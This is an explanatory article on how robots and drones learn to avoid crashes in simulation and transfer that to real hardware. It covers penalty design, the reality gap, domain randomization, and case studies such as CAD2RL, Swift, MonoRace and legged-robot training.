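# Transfer of catastrophe avoidance learned in simulation to real-world deployment

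## Why dangerous events are learned in simulation, and what the reality gap is

Sim-to-real transfer means training a control system in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. Engineers use it for drones, legged robots, cars and aircraft systems, and safety is one of the main reasons. A machine that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, some of which can destroy it or kill someone. In a simulator, it can crash as often as the training requires. Whether it then avoids crashes in the real world depends on how the training works and where the simulator differs from reality.

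### Learning from a penalty

Many such systems learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. A system's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it senses into what it does. At each step the policy picks an action, the surroundings change, and the training program gives a reward, such as one point for each metre a robot walks. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over an episode, which is a single run from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less, because the total weights a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

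A reward for walking does not by itself penalize falling over, so engineers add a catastrophe penalty, episode termination, or often both. A catastrophe penalty is a large negative reward given at the moment of a crash or fall. Episode termination ends the run at that moment, so the policy can earn nothing more. Termination alone deters falling only when the policy would otherwise have gained reward by continuing, as it does when every step brings positive reward. If most of the reward consists of deductions, for energy or for time taken, ending the run early avoids further deductions, and training may well produce a policy that falls early.

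How large does the penalty have to be? Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derived an answer. They treat a crash as a state that the system never leaves and in which it receives a reward of $-C$ at every step for ever. They also allow for states that are not yet a crash but from which every possible sequence of actions ends in one, and call these irrecoverable. Suppose that the crash follows within $H$ steps of entering such a state, and that ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. A policy that enters an irrecoverable state collects at best $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ for ever. A policy that stays safe collects at worst $r_{\min}$ for ever. Staying safe is always worth more if

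$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty $C$ has to be only about 0.11 if a crash happens within 10 steps of becoming unavoidable. If the crash can take 300 steps, $C$ has to exceed 19, because the policy keeps collecting ordinary reward until the crash and discounting shrinks the penalty.

That result concerns the best possible policy under known dynamics, but a policy in training has to be learned from experience, which may not include rare events. Suppose a drone earns one extra point by cutting a corner close to a wall, but once in 100,000 attempts a gust blows it into the wall, for a penalty of a million points. On average the shortcut is worth $1 - 1{,}000{,}000/100{,}000 = -9$ points, so a good policy would avoid it. The training program, however, estimates that value by averaging the attempts so far.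 Over 10,000 attempts, the chance that the gust never comes is $(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000}$, or about 90 per cent. In that case every attempt has returned one extra point, so the estimate is $+1$ and training favours the shortcut, however large the penalty is. The drone would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of even one collision.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue in *Trial without Error* that an agent with no predictive model of its surroundings will avoid a catastrophic action only if it has already tried that action or a similar one. A similar action can be enough because a neural network does generalise, for example from hitting one wall to avoiding another. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) extends the concern to testing, where plain random sampling cannot provide the guarantees a highly reliable system needs when failures are extremely rare.

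One collision would not be enough either, because an agent that learns from penalties has to keep experiencing disasters for as long as training lasts. Saunders and colleagues trained agents on Atari video games and designated certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as letting the paddle drift to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*. The penalty in *Pong* was larger than any reward an episode could yield. The agents learned to avoid the forbidden outcome most of the time, but the rate of catastrophes levelled off above zero. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes the mechanism. As a policy improves, disasters drop out of its recent experience, the network gradually overwrites what it had learned about them, and the policy drifts back towards causing them.

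### The case for simulated disasters

Some methods can prevent catastrophes during learning without a simulator. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a robot helicopter with a hard-coded rule that overrides the policy and gains height whenever the ground is too close. The paper says this approach works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. A person can also block dangerous actions as the system learns. Saunders and colleagues had someone watch every frame for four and a half hours and block catastrophic actions, then trained a second network to imitate the blocking. The network stopped every catastrophe in two Atari games. In a third, where the catastrophes were more varied, it cut deaths per frame from 0.005 to 0.0001. The researchers estimated that other Atari games would take years of human attention.

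Simulation removes the scarcity, because a simulated crash uses only computing time, which is plentiful. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm on about 100 million steps of simulated experience in eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores. At the arm's own pace of 25 steps a second, that would take 46 days of nonstop motion. Engineers can also replay the same gust from the same starting position to compare two versions of a policy, and they can make crashes as frequent as they like. If the program starts each run of the drone with the gust already blowing, so that one shortcut in ten ends in the wall, 10,000 attempts contain about 1,000 collisions. But the drone then learns in a world where such collisions are 10,000 times as common as in reality, and it will be too cautious around corners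 unless the designers correct for this.

Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, make the same argument about two-legged robots. Learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions, which on hardware would mean months of falls, repairs and supervision. Even then, the robot would get little practice with the rare disturbances it most needs to learn to handle.

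*Concrete Problems* argues that more exploration in simulation leaves less opportunity for catastrophe, but that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary because many complex situations cannot be simulated perfectly. As a compromise, it suggests that agents learn about danger in the simulator and then act more conservatively outside it. It leaves open how to update a policy safely from simulated experience that misrepresents the consequences of actions. It also warns that if the simulated catastrophes are idiosyncratic, an agent may learn only those particular ones.

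Walking robots, at least, now need less real-world exploration than the agenda expected. Bao and colleagues describe an early stage in which engineers trained policies in simulation and then continued training them on the robot. They report that the dominant approach is now zero-shot transfer, in which the policy runs on the robot without further training. Engineers still use real data, but mostly as measurements for correcting the simulator. A different reservation from Saunders and colleagues has held up better. They noted that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

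### The reality gap and its sources

The lemma about penalties holds for whatever dynamics the policy trains on. In a simulator those are the simulator's dynamics, and a policy that is perfectly safe there has a guarantee about the wrong world. The differences between a simulator and the world that change how a policy behaves make up the reality gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, the most thorough recent survey, separate it from the performance gap, which they define for a policy $\pi$ as

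$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|,$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward in each setting. The two can come apart. A crude simulator does no harm if the policy tolerates its errors, and an excellent one can still ruin a policy that leans on the single thing it has wrong. Since no simulator is perfect, the survey takes a small performance gap as the proper goal.

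The performance gap is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, though, because $J$ is an average. A policy that walks slightly faster on the real robot but has a destructive fall once a month may show hardly any gap. Limits on average harm can also hide rare catastrophes, and a robot can stay within such a limit in simulation but exceed it in the real world.

The sources of the gap are many, and Aljalbout and colleagues go through them at length. In the dynamics, simulators usually assume perfectly rigid parts with known masses, where real limbs bend, vibrate and wear. Few simulators include the battery. Its voltage drops under load and the available torque drops with it, so a real robot is weakest during a sudden hard movement, which is presumably what a stumbling robot needs. Actuators, the motors and gears that carry out commands, typically deliver the requested torque at once in simulation.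 Bao and colleagues write out what happens in a real motor. The current $i$, to which torque is proportional, obeys

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \frac{1}{L}\left(v - R\,i - k_e\,\omega\right),$$

with $v$ the applied voltage, $R$ the resistance, $L$ the inductance and $k_e\omega$ a counter-voltage that grows with the motor's speed $\omega$. The inductance makes torque arrive late, and the counter-voltage caps it at high speed. A policy that never met either effect in training tends to be too aggressive or badly timed.

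Sensing is cleaner in simulation too. Many simulators add noise of a fixed size to true values, whereas real sensors drift, drop out, and err more on some surfaces or in some light than in others. In a real system, the sensor, the network link, and the electronics that drive the motor all add delay. Contact is hard to simulate because real surfaces deform and alternate between sticking and slipping, while simulators use a few contact points and a simple law of friction. Policies trained on hard, flat floors fail on carpet and grass. Simulated people mostly follow preset motions with a few basic reactions, so a policy can come to rely on pedestrians always stepping aside.

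The survey also lists two differences between simulators and real machines that are directly relevant to catastrophe training. The simulator can end an episode on an exact collision signal that no sensor on the real machine provides. Real machines also often have safety devices that the simulator leaves out, such as virtual walls or an automatic slow stop when communication fails, so the policy does not encounter them until deployment.

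Training searches for whatever raises the reward, including errors in the simulator, so these errors do not average out like noise. Researchers call it model exploitation when a policy scores well by relying on its simulator's mistakes. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) cites agents that learned to exploit a physics engine for an unexpected advantage. In catastrophe training, the equivalent would be a place where the simulator fails to register a crash. The policy would learn that the place is safe and go there.

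### Fitting the simulator, varying it, and training on real data

Aljalbout and colleagues divide remedies for the reality gap into those that reduce it and those that make the policy robust to it. The basic tool for reducing the gap is system identification, which means tuning the simulator's parameters until it reproduces recordings from the real machine. In Bao and colleagues' formulation, engineers run the robot through movements chosen to expose errors, then search for the parameters $\theta$ and time delay $\Delta$ that minimise the total mismatch between recorded and simulated outputs, plus a term that keeps $\theta$ near an initial guess. For the two-legged robot Cassie, this involved separate experiments to measure the springiness and damping of its feet.

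Recordings do not always determine the simulator's parameters. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block, where high resistance may come from a heavy block or from high friction. This ambiguity causes errors only when the situation changes. A 2 kg block with a friction coefficient of 0.3 and a 1 kg block with a coefficient of 0.6 resist a slow, steady push equally, but if the robot releases both at the same speed, the first slides twice as far. Parameters also shift as the machine wears, and no parameter values can reproduce an effect that the equations omit. Some engineers therefore train a network to correct the simulator's predictions, and others replace the equations with a learned simulator, a network trained on recordings.

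Domain randomization takes the second route. Instead of one simulator that is as accurate as possible, the policy trains on many with different settings $\xi$, and the objective becomes the average over all of them:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[ J(\theta, \xi) \right],$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the policy's own parameters and $p(\xi)$ for the range of simulators. The idea is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace it to work by Nick Jakobi in the 1990s, who added noise to simulated sensors and motors.

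*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) randomized the appearance of simulated scenes. The researchers trained a network to locate simple objects on a table from a single camera image, using only crude, unrealistic computer renderings. Each rendering had random colours and patterns on every surface, random lights, a slightly displaced camera and up to ten distracting objects. They hoped that with enough variety the real world would look like one more variation to the network, and it largely did. On 480 real photographs the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, against 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. This three- to fivefold increase in error is an ordinary reality gap, and here it was small enough for a robot to grasp objects. Some cases were much worse than the average. For a partly hidden tetrahedron, for example,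 the mean error was 3.2 cm, and the errors varied very widely.

Peng and colleagues randomized the dynamics of a simulation in which a robot arm had to push a puck to a target. In each episode, the program drew new values for 95 parameters. Each link's mass ranged from 0.25 to 4 times its nominal value, and joint damping ranged from 0.2 to 20 times. The program also varied the interval between actions to simulate delay, and added noise to every sensor reading. The network had a memory so that it could infer the properties of the arm and puck from the first movements. The researchers then removed these features one at a time and tested each version on the real arm.

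| Training in simulation | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full randomization, network with memory | 0.89 | 28 |
| Same, but fixed mass of each link | 0.64 | 22 |
| Same, but fixed puck friction | 0.48 | 27 |
| Same, but fixed interval between actions | 0.29 | 17 |
| Same, but no sensor noise | 0.25 | 12 |
| Full randomization, network without memory | 0.67 | 12 |
| No randomization, network without memory | 0.00 | 10 |

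Delay and sensor noise, which an engineer might have considered minor, mattered more than mass or friction. The full version also worked with a packet of crisps taped under the puck, which nobody had simulated. These results are impressive for pushing a puck, where failure does no harm, but 28 trials are far too few to provide evidence about catastrophes. A machine that crashed in 10% of trials would still have about a 5% chance of completing 28 trials without a crash.

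*Learning When to Stop* (2026) calls domain randomization the dominant way of dealing with the reality gap, but the method has well-known limits. Designers choose the parameter ranges largely by rule of thumb. Ranges that are too narrow exclude real conditions, while overly wide ones produce an overly cautious policy or none at all. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, notes that even methods that adjust the ranges automatically vary only the parameters somebody selected. *World Models* (2026) adds that every variation runs inside the same physics engine, so if the engine treats all contact as rigid, contact stays rigid under every random setting. Training also optimizes average performance, so a policy can do well overall and still fail in a small part of the range, where real conditions may lie.

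The third remedy is fine-tuning, which continues the training on the real machine or on data from it. Tobin and colleagues note that this is often faster than learning there from scratch, and recent work on robot arms mixes real and simulated data from the start. Training on real data makes good sense for skills the robot uses all the time, but it is awkward for catastrophe avoidance because the data will contain few disasters or none. The *Pong* agents suggest that a policy can forget a lesson that training no longer repeats. Saunders and colleagues warned in a related setting that further reinforcement learning can introduce catastrophic behaviour into a policy that began safe.

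### Avoidance and recovery

Avoidance means staying out of a dangerous state, and recovery means regaining control once inside it. They ask different things of a simulator.

Thomas and colleagues illustrate irrecoverable states by comparing a car that can still stop for a pedestrian with one that is so close and fast that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. An engineer can specify in advance that a collision is bad, but when a collision becomes inevitable depends on the dynamics, which the policy has to learn from the simulator. At 20 metres per second, a car needs about 29 metres to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and about 58 metres on a wet road with a coefficient of 0.35. A policy trained only on the dry road could brake 40 metres from the pedestrian and never have an accident in training, but on the wet road it would hit the pedestrian at about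 11 metres per second.

Here the simulator was wrong about where danger begins, and the fix is fairly crude. The designers can randomize the friction, or make the policy brake at 80 metres and accept a slower journey. They do not need to know anything about the collision itself, which the simulation leaves out anyway because each episode ends at the moment of impact.

Suppose instead that the car is already sliding sideways and the policy has to bring it back. The simulator must now be accurate about what happens after danger begins, as well as where it begins. It has to model how the tyres behave past the limit of their grip, how the weight shifts, and how late the steering responds, and its errors compound over several seconds. Ending the episode at the start of the skid would remove the experience that the policy needs. A wider safety margin would not help either, because the car is already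 past it.

Thomas and colleagues define a state as irrecoverable only if no sequence of actions can save it, so the exact edge of danger depends on how good the best rescue is. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* similarly notes that an aircraft can safely dive towards the ground if it can pull out in time. A policy that operates right up to the edge therefore also needs the physics of recovery, while one that keeps well back can manage without it.

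The physics of recovery is also the hardest to check. System identification and learned corrections both need recordings from the real machine, and while recordings of normal driving are plentiful, someone has to cause a skid to record one. Bao and colleagues note that data from real machines is costly and constrained by safety, and that corrections learned from it often fail outside the conditions in which engineers collected it.

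## Drones trained to avoid collisions on synthetic images

A policy needs to account for very little aerodynamics to keep a slow-moving drone off the walls of a corridor, because the drone's built-in flight controller keeps it level and the policy only has to pick a direction. The hard part is seeing where the open space is, so the most important part of the reality gap is the difference between rendered and real images. Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, tried to close this gap by training a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, entirely on computer-generated images. *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018) names this work as the inspiration for the randomized renderings of Tobin and colleagues.

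### Labels from simulated collisions

Sadeghi and Levine built 24 hallways in 3D modelling software and put furniture in some of them. They rendered images that looked far from real, with wall textures from a pool of 200, randomly placed lights, and varied camera heights and angles.

The network takes a single colour image and divides it into a grid of 41 by 41 cells. Each cell stands for the action of flying at a fixed speed towards whatever appears there. The network was first trained to predict whether there was an obstacle within one metre in each cell's direction. The simulator generated the training labels by tracing a line through each cell and checking whether it hit anything within that distance.

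A clear metre ahead does not make a direction safe, because it may lead into a narrow dead end. It also works the other way round, since a drone can often swerve around an obstacle less than a metre off. So in a second stage the simulator labelled each cell by what happened next. It put the drone at a random spot, tried all 1,681 directions from that same spot, and after each one let the current policy fly on for a few steps. The reward at each step was

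$$R = \min\left(1, \frac{d - r}{\tau - r}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, $r$ is the drone's radius, and $\tau$ is a small distance beyond which extra room earns nothing more. A collision earned zero and ended the episode. The network learned to predict the discounted total,

$$Q(I_t, a_t) = \sum_{s=t}^{t+H} \gamma^{\,s-t} R_s,$$

for each action $a_t$ given the image $I_t$, with $H = 5$. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, a direction that stays clear throughout scores nearly 6, while one that hits a wall two steps after the first scores at most about 2. There is no separate catastrophe penalty. Flying never earns a negative reward here, so episode termination is enough of a deterrent.

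In flight, the drone heads for the cell with the highest predicted score and chooses again with each new image, so it can correct for drift. It has no map or depth sensor. A physical drone could not have produced these labels, because it would have had to return to exactly the same spot 1,681 times for every image.

### Results in real corridors

Sadeghi and Levine flew the finished policy in two university buildings, Cory Hall and the narrower Sutardja Dai Hall. For comparison, they also flew the network from the first stage of training, which had been their strongest baseline in simulation.

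| Building | Controller | Distance flown | Collisions | Metres per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cory Hall | First stage only | 162 m | 13 | 12.5 |
| Cory Hall | Full training | 164 m | 6 | 27.3 |
| Sutardja Dai Hall | First stage only | 53 m | 7 | 7.6 |
| Sutardja Dai Hall | Full training | 55 m | 4 | 13.7 |

Full training halved the collisions, from 20 to 10 over nearly equal distances. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because two equally good controllers would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten.

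The policy transferred to a real drone. Though trained only on crude renderings, it could steer around corners, through a doorway and past a chair that someone had just put in its way. But it still hit something every one or two minutes while flying at about 0.2 metres per second. It did far better in a realistic 3D scan of a Cory Hall hallway, where about 40% of simulated flights covered 1.2 kilometres without a collision. At the collision rate measured in the real building, a flight of that length would include about 44 collisions. The real flights were subject to air currents and imperfect stabilisation. The researchers attributed the worse results in Sutardja Dai Hall to its narrower hallways, glossy blank walls and stronger air currents.

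In one crash, the drone flew into a hallway's reflection in a glass door. None of the training hallways contained a reflective door. The wall textures included glass, but this texture did not mirror open space, and varying the colour and lighting could not have produced such a reflection.

Sadeghi and Levine tested what the randomization contributed without flying, since enough real flights for a statistical comparison would have taken too long. They collected 620 images with a depth camera and had differently trained networks mark the free space in each. Training on randomized hallways gave better predictions than training on the same hallways with fixed textures and lights. It also gave better predictions than training on the realistic scan, even though the scan came from one of the buildings in the test. This is good evidence that variety matters more than realism for recognising open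 space, but weaker evidence about collisions. The scan probably had fewer layouts as well as fewer textures, so the comparison does not isolate realism.

### Eleven thousand real crashes

Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, doubted that training in simulation would work outside simple settings. They objected that Sadeghi and Levine had tested mostly in empty corridors, where a drone can steer by the converging lines of the floor and walls, which a simulator reproduces well. They argued that the gap between simulated and real images is much wider in cluttered spaces, so they collected collisions in the real world instead.

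Their drone was a cheap hobby model inside a protective hull. It took off, picked a random direction, and flew straight until it hit something. The accelerometer recorded the moment of impact, and the drone then backtracked to its starting point and picked another direction. It crashed 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments over 40 hours of flight. After an initial round, the researchers flew the drone with the partly trained policy, so the later crashes were ones the policy had failed to avoid.

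The researchers labelled the images only by when in the flight they were taken. They marked images from the start of each flight as safe to fly towards and images from just before the impact as unsafe, and discarded those in between. A network learned to tell the two kinds apart. To steer, the drone ran the network on the whole camera image and on its left and right portions. If the whole image looked safe, the drone flew forward while turning towards the safer side. Otherwise it stopped and turned until the way ahead looked clear.

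Gandhi and colleagues compared this policy with one that steered by estimating depth from the same camera, and with people who steered by joystick, seeing only the camera image. Each flew five times in each of six environments.

| Average distance before a collision | Depth estimates | Trained on crashes | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass doors | 3.1 m | 27.9 m | 84.0 m |
| Office floor | 14.0 m | 54.0 m | 99.9 m |
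| Entrance hall with glass walls | 13.4 m | 42.3 m | 119.6 m |
| Straight hallway | 24.9 m | 115.2 m | 95.7 m |
| Same hallway with chairs | 25.5 m | 86.9 m | 69.3 m |
| Short corridors with right-angle turns | 11.6 m | 22.4 m | 70.6 m |

The policy beat the depth estimates in every environment and beat people in the straight hallway, with and without chairs. The office floor and the entrance hall had also been in the training data, so only four of the environments were new. No one flew the two research groups' policies in the same building, and the two papers' distances are not comparable. These results therefore do not test the criticism of simulation.

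Near glass doors, a drone steering by estimated depth did worse than one flying straight, because glass makes the nearest obstacle look farther away. The crash-trained drone flew nine times as far. Gandhi and colleagues tentatively suggest that it had learned visual features of glass from hitting it. Training on real crashes can expose a drone to hazards its designers did not think of, if the building contains them. Sadeghi and Levine could also have modelled reflective doors in their simulation, but only after learning that they were a problem.

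This method depended on the drone's 11,500 crashes being harmless. The drone flew at roughly half a metre per second, and its hull was cheap to replace. A racing drone flies some 40 times faster, and crashing one that many times would be too expensive.

### Swift: fifty seconds of real flight

In drone racing, pilots fly through a series of gates at the limit of what their drones can do. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built an autonomous drone called Swift and raced it against three human champions. Accurate physics matters again at these speeds, because a slight error in thrust or timing can put the drone into a gate.

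Swift's policy does not process images at all. A separate perception system combines the camera with motion sensors, recognises the corners of the gates, and works out the drone's position and speed. The policy, a small network, turns those estimates into commands for total thrust and rates of rotation. In simulation, it trained on the reward

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{prog}} + r_t^{\text{perc}} + r_t^{\text{cmd}} - r_t^{\text{crash}}.$$

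The reward function has terms for progress towards the next gate, keeping that gate in view, and smooth control. A crash, which means hitting a gate or leaving the permitted space, incurs a penalty of 5 and ends the episode. The basic training ran for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

Kaufmann and colleagues then measured where the simulator was wrong. They flew the policy around the real track three times, about 50 seconds in all, while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. They used the data to fit two residual models, which predict a simulation's remaining errors so that training can include them.

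One model corrects the simulator's physics. For any given state and thrust, it finds the five most similar moments in the recordings and averages the difference between real and simulated acceleration. The other model reproduces errors in perception. At speed, motion blur makes the estimated position drift, and the drift varies from one flight to the next. A statistical model called a Gaussian process captures this variation, and the simulator draws a new pattern of drift from it for each run. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. Repeating the whole procedure with the improved policy made almost no difference.

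The real data came from three races of three full laps each, presumably without crashes. It described ordinary fast flight, and the crashes came from the simulator. This is much less demanding than crashing a real drone for 40 hours, but the figure of 50 seconds understates how much real measurement was involved, because the simulator's aerodynamic model already came from real flights on the same track, and its battery and motor models came from the drone's logs.

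To check whether the corrections mattered, Kaufmann and colleagues tested Swift against other controllers, including one trained with domain randomization, in simulations with realistic aerodynamics, realistic perception errors, or both. Only Swift completed any laps, and it completed all of them. The test favoured Swift because only Swift had trained on such data, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair. The other controllers all improved when given the same model of perception errors, but only Swift finished reliably.

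### How Swift lost

Swift won 15 of 25 races: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, by half a second. It lost 8 of the 25 races after a collision, 4 with the opponent and 4 with a gate, and lost 2 more because it was slower. Swift may have crashed in more than 8 races, because a drone that crashed could still win if its opponent crashed earlier on the track.

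Swift collided with gates and with opponents for different reasons. The simulator included gates and penalised collisions with them, but Swift still hit them. This is partly a trade-off, since the policy maximises average reward and a racing line that passes close to a gate is faster. The simulator did not include opponents, and Swift has no information about the other drone, so it could not have learned to avoid one. More accurate simulated aerodynamics would not have changed that. Human pilots often slow down when they have a clear lead to reduce the risk of a crash. Swift does not, because it cannot detect that it is leading.

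People also recovered better from crashes. Kaufmann and colleagues write that human pilots can crash at full speed and carry on if the hardware still works, whereas "Swift was not trained to recover after a crash." This limitation was almost inevitable because every simulated training episode ended on impact.

### Collisions in later high-speed flight

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that raced on a track where its designers had neither the motion-capture system nor the ample time that Swift's designers had. With one camera and a top speed of 28 metres per second, it won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, beating the other autonomous teams and three human champions.

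Its policy sends commands directly to the motors. The team trained it in a simplified simulator with heavy domain randomization, varying most physical parameters by 40 or 50% in most versions. During the fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds differed considerably from the simulator's standard values, sometimes by more than 30%, but the drone stayed stable. So although randomization failed in Swift's simulated tests, wide enough randomization could handle the physics of racing without a residual model.

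The trained drones still crashed. The team's most reliable network succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88.4%), and the team attributes most mishaps to development or hardware problems. The network that won the time trial completed 5 of 7 flights. It crashed in the other two because hard manoeuvres and vibration exceeded the accelerometer's limit of 16 times gravity, which made the drone's estimate of its position badly wrong. The team changed the software to use accelerations predicted by a model of the drone whenever the limit was exceeded, and the next three flights succeeded. The drone crashed in two other flights after electrical interference from a camera cable. The camera failed completely in one, and 75% of the images were corrupted in the other.

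The simulations largely failed to predict these results. Bahnam and colleagues ran each network 100 times in simulation. Lap times closely matched the real ones, but crash rates did not, because the simulator left out errors in vision-based position estimates. This is a problem for certifying drones in simulation, since safety depends on the crash rate.

The drone also could not detect other aircraft. In a race between four autonomous drones, it started first, caught up with slower ones, and flew into one of them. Two years after Swift, the fastest system still could not avoid opponents.

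Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of policies for 32-gram drones against each other in simulation, mainly rewarding each for passing gates and finishing laps first. Their policy flew more cautiously after its opponent crashed, reducing its top speed from 9.9 to 8.7 metres per second, an adjustment Swift could not make. Both this policy and one trained alone to make progress along the track avoided collisions in simulation but collided in the real world, where the policy trained in competition collided less.

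The policy handled unfamiliar opponents poorly. It crashed in all three real races against an erratic opponent whose policy had transferred badly, twice while clearly ahead. It had also learned to block. In one real race, a leading drone swung wide before a gate and forced its rival into the frame. The reward had no term for blocking and no penalty for causing another drone to crash. These results come from a handful of races in which motion capture supplied every position, so they provide little evidence about rates, but they suggest that training against a simulated opponent helps mainly against opponents that behave similarly.

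Tests with static obstacles look better. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) reports a 100% success rate in real flight on three tracks, with lap times 16 to 23% longer than in an intermediate test that combined the real drone's dynamics with simulated images. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) reports no intrusions into obstacles in ten real flights, which covered a tenth of its simulated test cases. That result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%. The same policy had done worse in a second, more detailed simulator, where the average deepest intrusion grew from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres and the worst reached 97 millimetres. The researchers propose enlarging the obstacles by a matching margin during training, which is a sensible way to allow for known errors in the simulator.

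In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a drone trained on simulated event images, which record changes in brightness, flew through three real obstacle courses. It finished without touching anything in 5 of 5, 5 of 6 and 4 of 6 flights. The drone had no trouble with courses made mostly of poles, but it did have trouble with plants, screens and stacked blocks. Both crashes on the densest course happened in cluttered pockets, where the policy had also tended to fail in simulation. In this case the simulator did predict the kind of crash, perhaps because it also simulated what the camera would record. Moving obstacles have been tested less. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small drone trained with randomized thrust, drag and delays avoided two obstacles approaching it in a real arena.

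### Varied appearance and measured physics

Randomizing appearance works so well partly because it does not change the correct action. A drone should fly in the same direction down a corridor whether the walls are red or wooden, so designers can vary the walls freely and the network loses nothing by ignoring them. But a drone with 40% more thrust should fly differently, and a policy that must handle the whole range of thrust has to leave room for the worst case. Bahnam and colleagues found that their more cautious networks were slower and more reliable. The most reliable took about 23 seconds to complete the course, against about 16 for the fastest, which had trained with narrower ranges for some parameters. The networks were also trained with different rewards, so randomization explains only part of the difference.

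How much physics a simulator must model also depends on what the policy controls. Sadeghi and Levine's network chose only a direction, and the drone itself handled the flying. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) cites an argument by Truong and colleagues that this division can make a crude simulator better than a detailed one, because the policy cannot learn to depend on errors in physics it never deals with. The paper also describes the opposite approach, in which Azzam and colleagues trained a drone policy without randomization in a carefully measured simulator. That policy succeeded in 90% of real trials.

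Even for images, a small amount of real data helps a lot. The VentureBeat article *AI guides single camera drone through hallways its never seen before* describes later work at Berkeley that combined 17 million simulated data points with 14,000 from about an hour of real flight in one hallway. The resulting policy helped a 27-gram drone avoid collisions in buildings it had never flown in. Díez and Aznar similarly found that training a ground robot on 45,225 simulated images and 4,556 real ones worked better than training it on either set alone. The gate detector in Abu Dhabi also learned from a mixture, with seven synthetic images for every real one.

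Other errors come from the individual machine and can only be found by measurement. The camera on the Abu Dhabi drone sat on a flexible mount that shifted after every impact or repair. The team would fly a lap with one of its safer networks, compare the outlines of the gates in the images with where they should have appeared, and adjust the assumed camera angle until the two matched. Swift's corrections were also specific to one drone on one track, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the system can fail if the lighting differs from what it was during training.

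## Legged robots trained on simulated falls

Swift could not continue after a crash because all its training runs ended on impact. Engineers usually train walking robots the same way, ending each run when the robot falls. This matters more for a walking robot, because a push or a loose stone can knock it over at any moment and each fall may damage it.

### Training in thousands of parallel simulations

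Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, describe a typical set-up for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot the size of a dog. Their simulator runs 4,096 copies of the robot at once. Fifty times a second, the policy reads each copy's joint angles and speeds, the rotation and tilt of its body, the commanded walking speed and the policy's own previous action. It then picks a target angle for each of the 12 joints, and a simple controller converts each target $a$ into a torque

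$$\tau = K_p\,(a - q) - K_d\,\dot{q},$$

where $q$ is the joint's current angle, $\dot{q}$ is its speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ set how stiffly the joint moves and how strongly it damps its own motion. After every 24 steps, the training program pools the experience of all the copies and updates the policy. It does this 20,000 times. That comes to nearly two billion steps, which would take a single robot about 15 months of nonstop walking.

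Early in training, the copies mostly fall. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that in many walking tasks, an episode ends when the robot's body drops below a set height or hits something. The copy then restarts on its feet. The lost reward lowers the training program's estimate of the value of the state just before the fall, then of the states that led there, and the policy learns to correct a lean before it becomes a fall. Ending the episode also saves computing time, since a robot lying on its back produces little experience useful for walking.

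The torque equation leaves out a real motor's delay, torque limits and gear friction. When a robot stumbles, a small delay can make the foot land too late to catch the body. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced the idealised motor with a neural network trained on recordings from the real one. The network predicts the torque the motor will produce, and the simulator applies it to the joint. The recordings already include the effects of friction and delay, so nobody has to write equations for them. Dao and Fern point out that such models often need torque or contact sensors that many robots lack.

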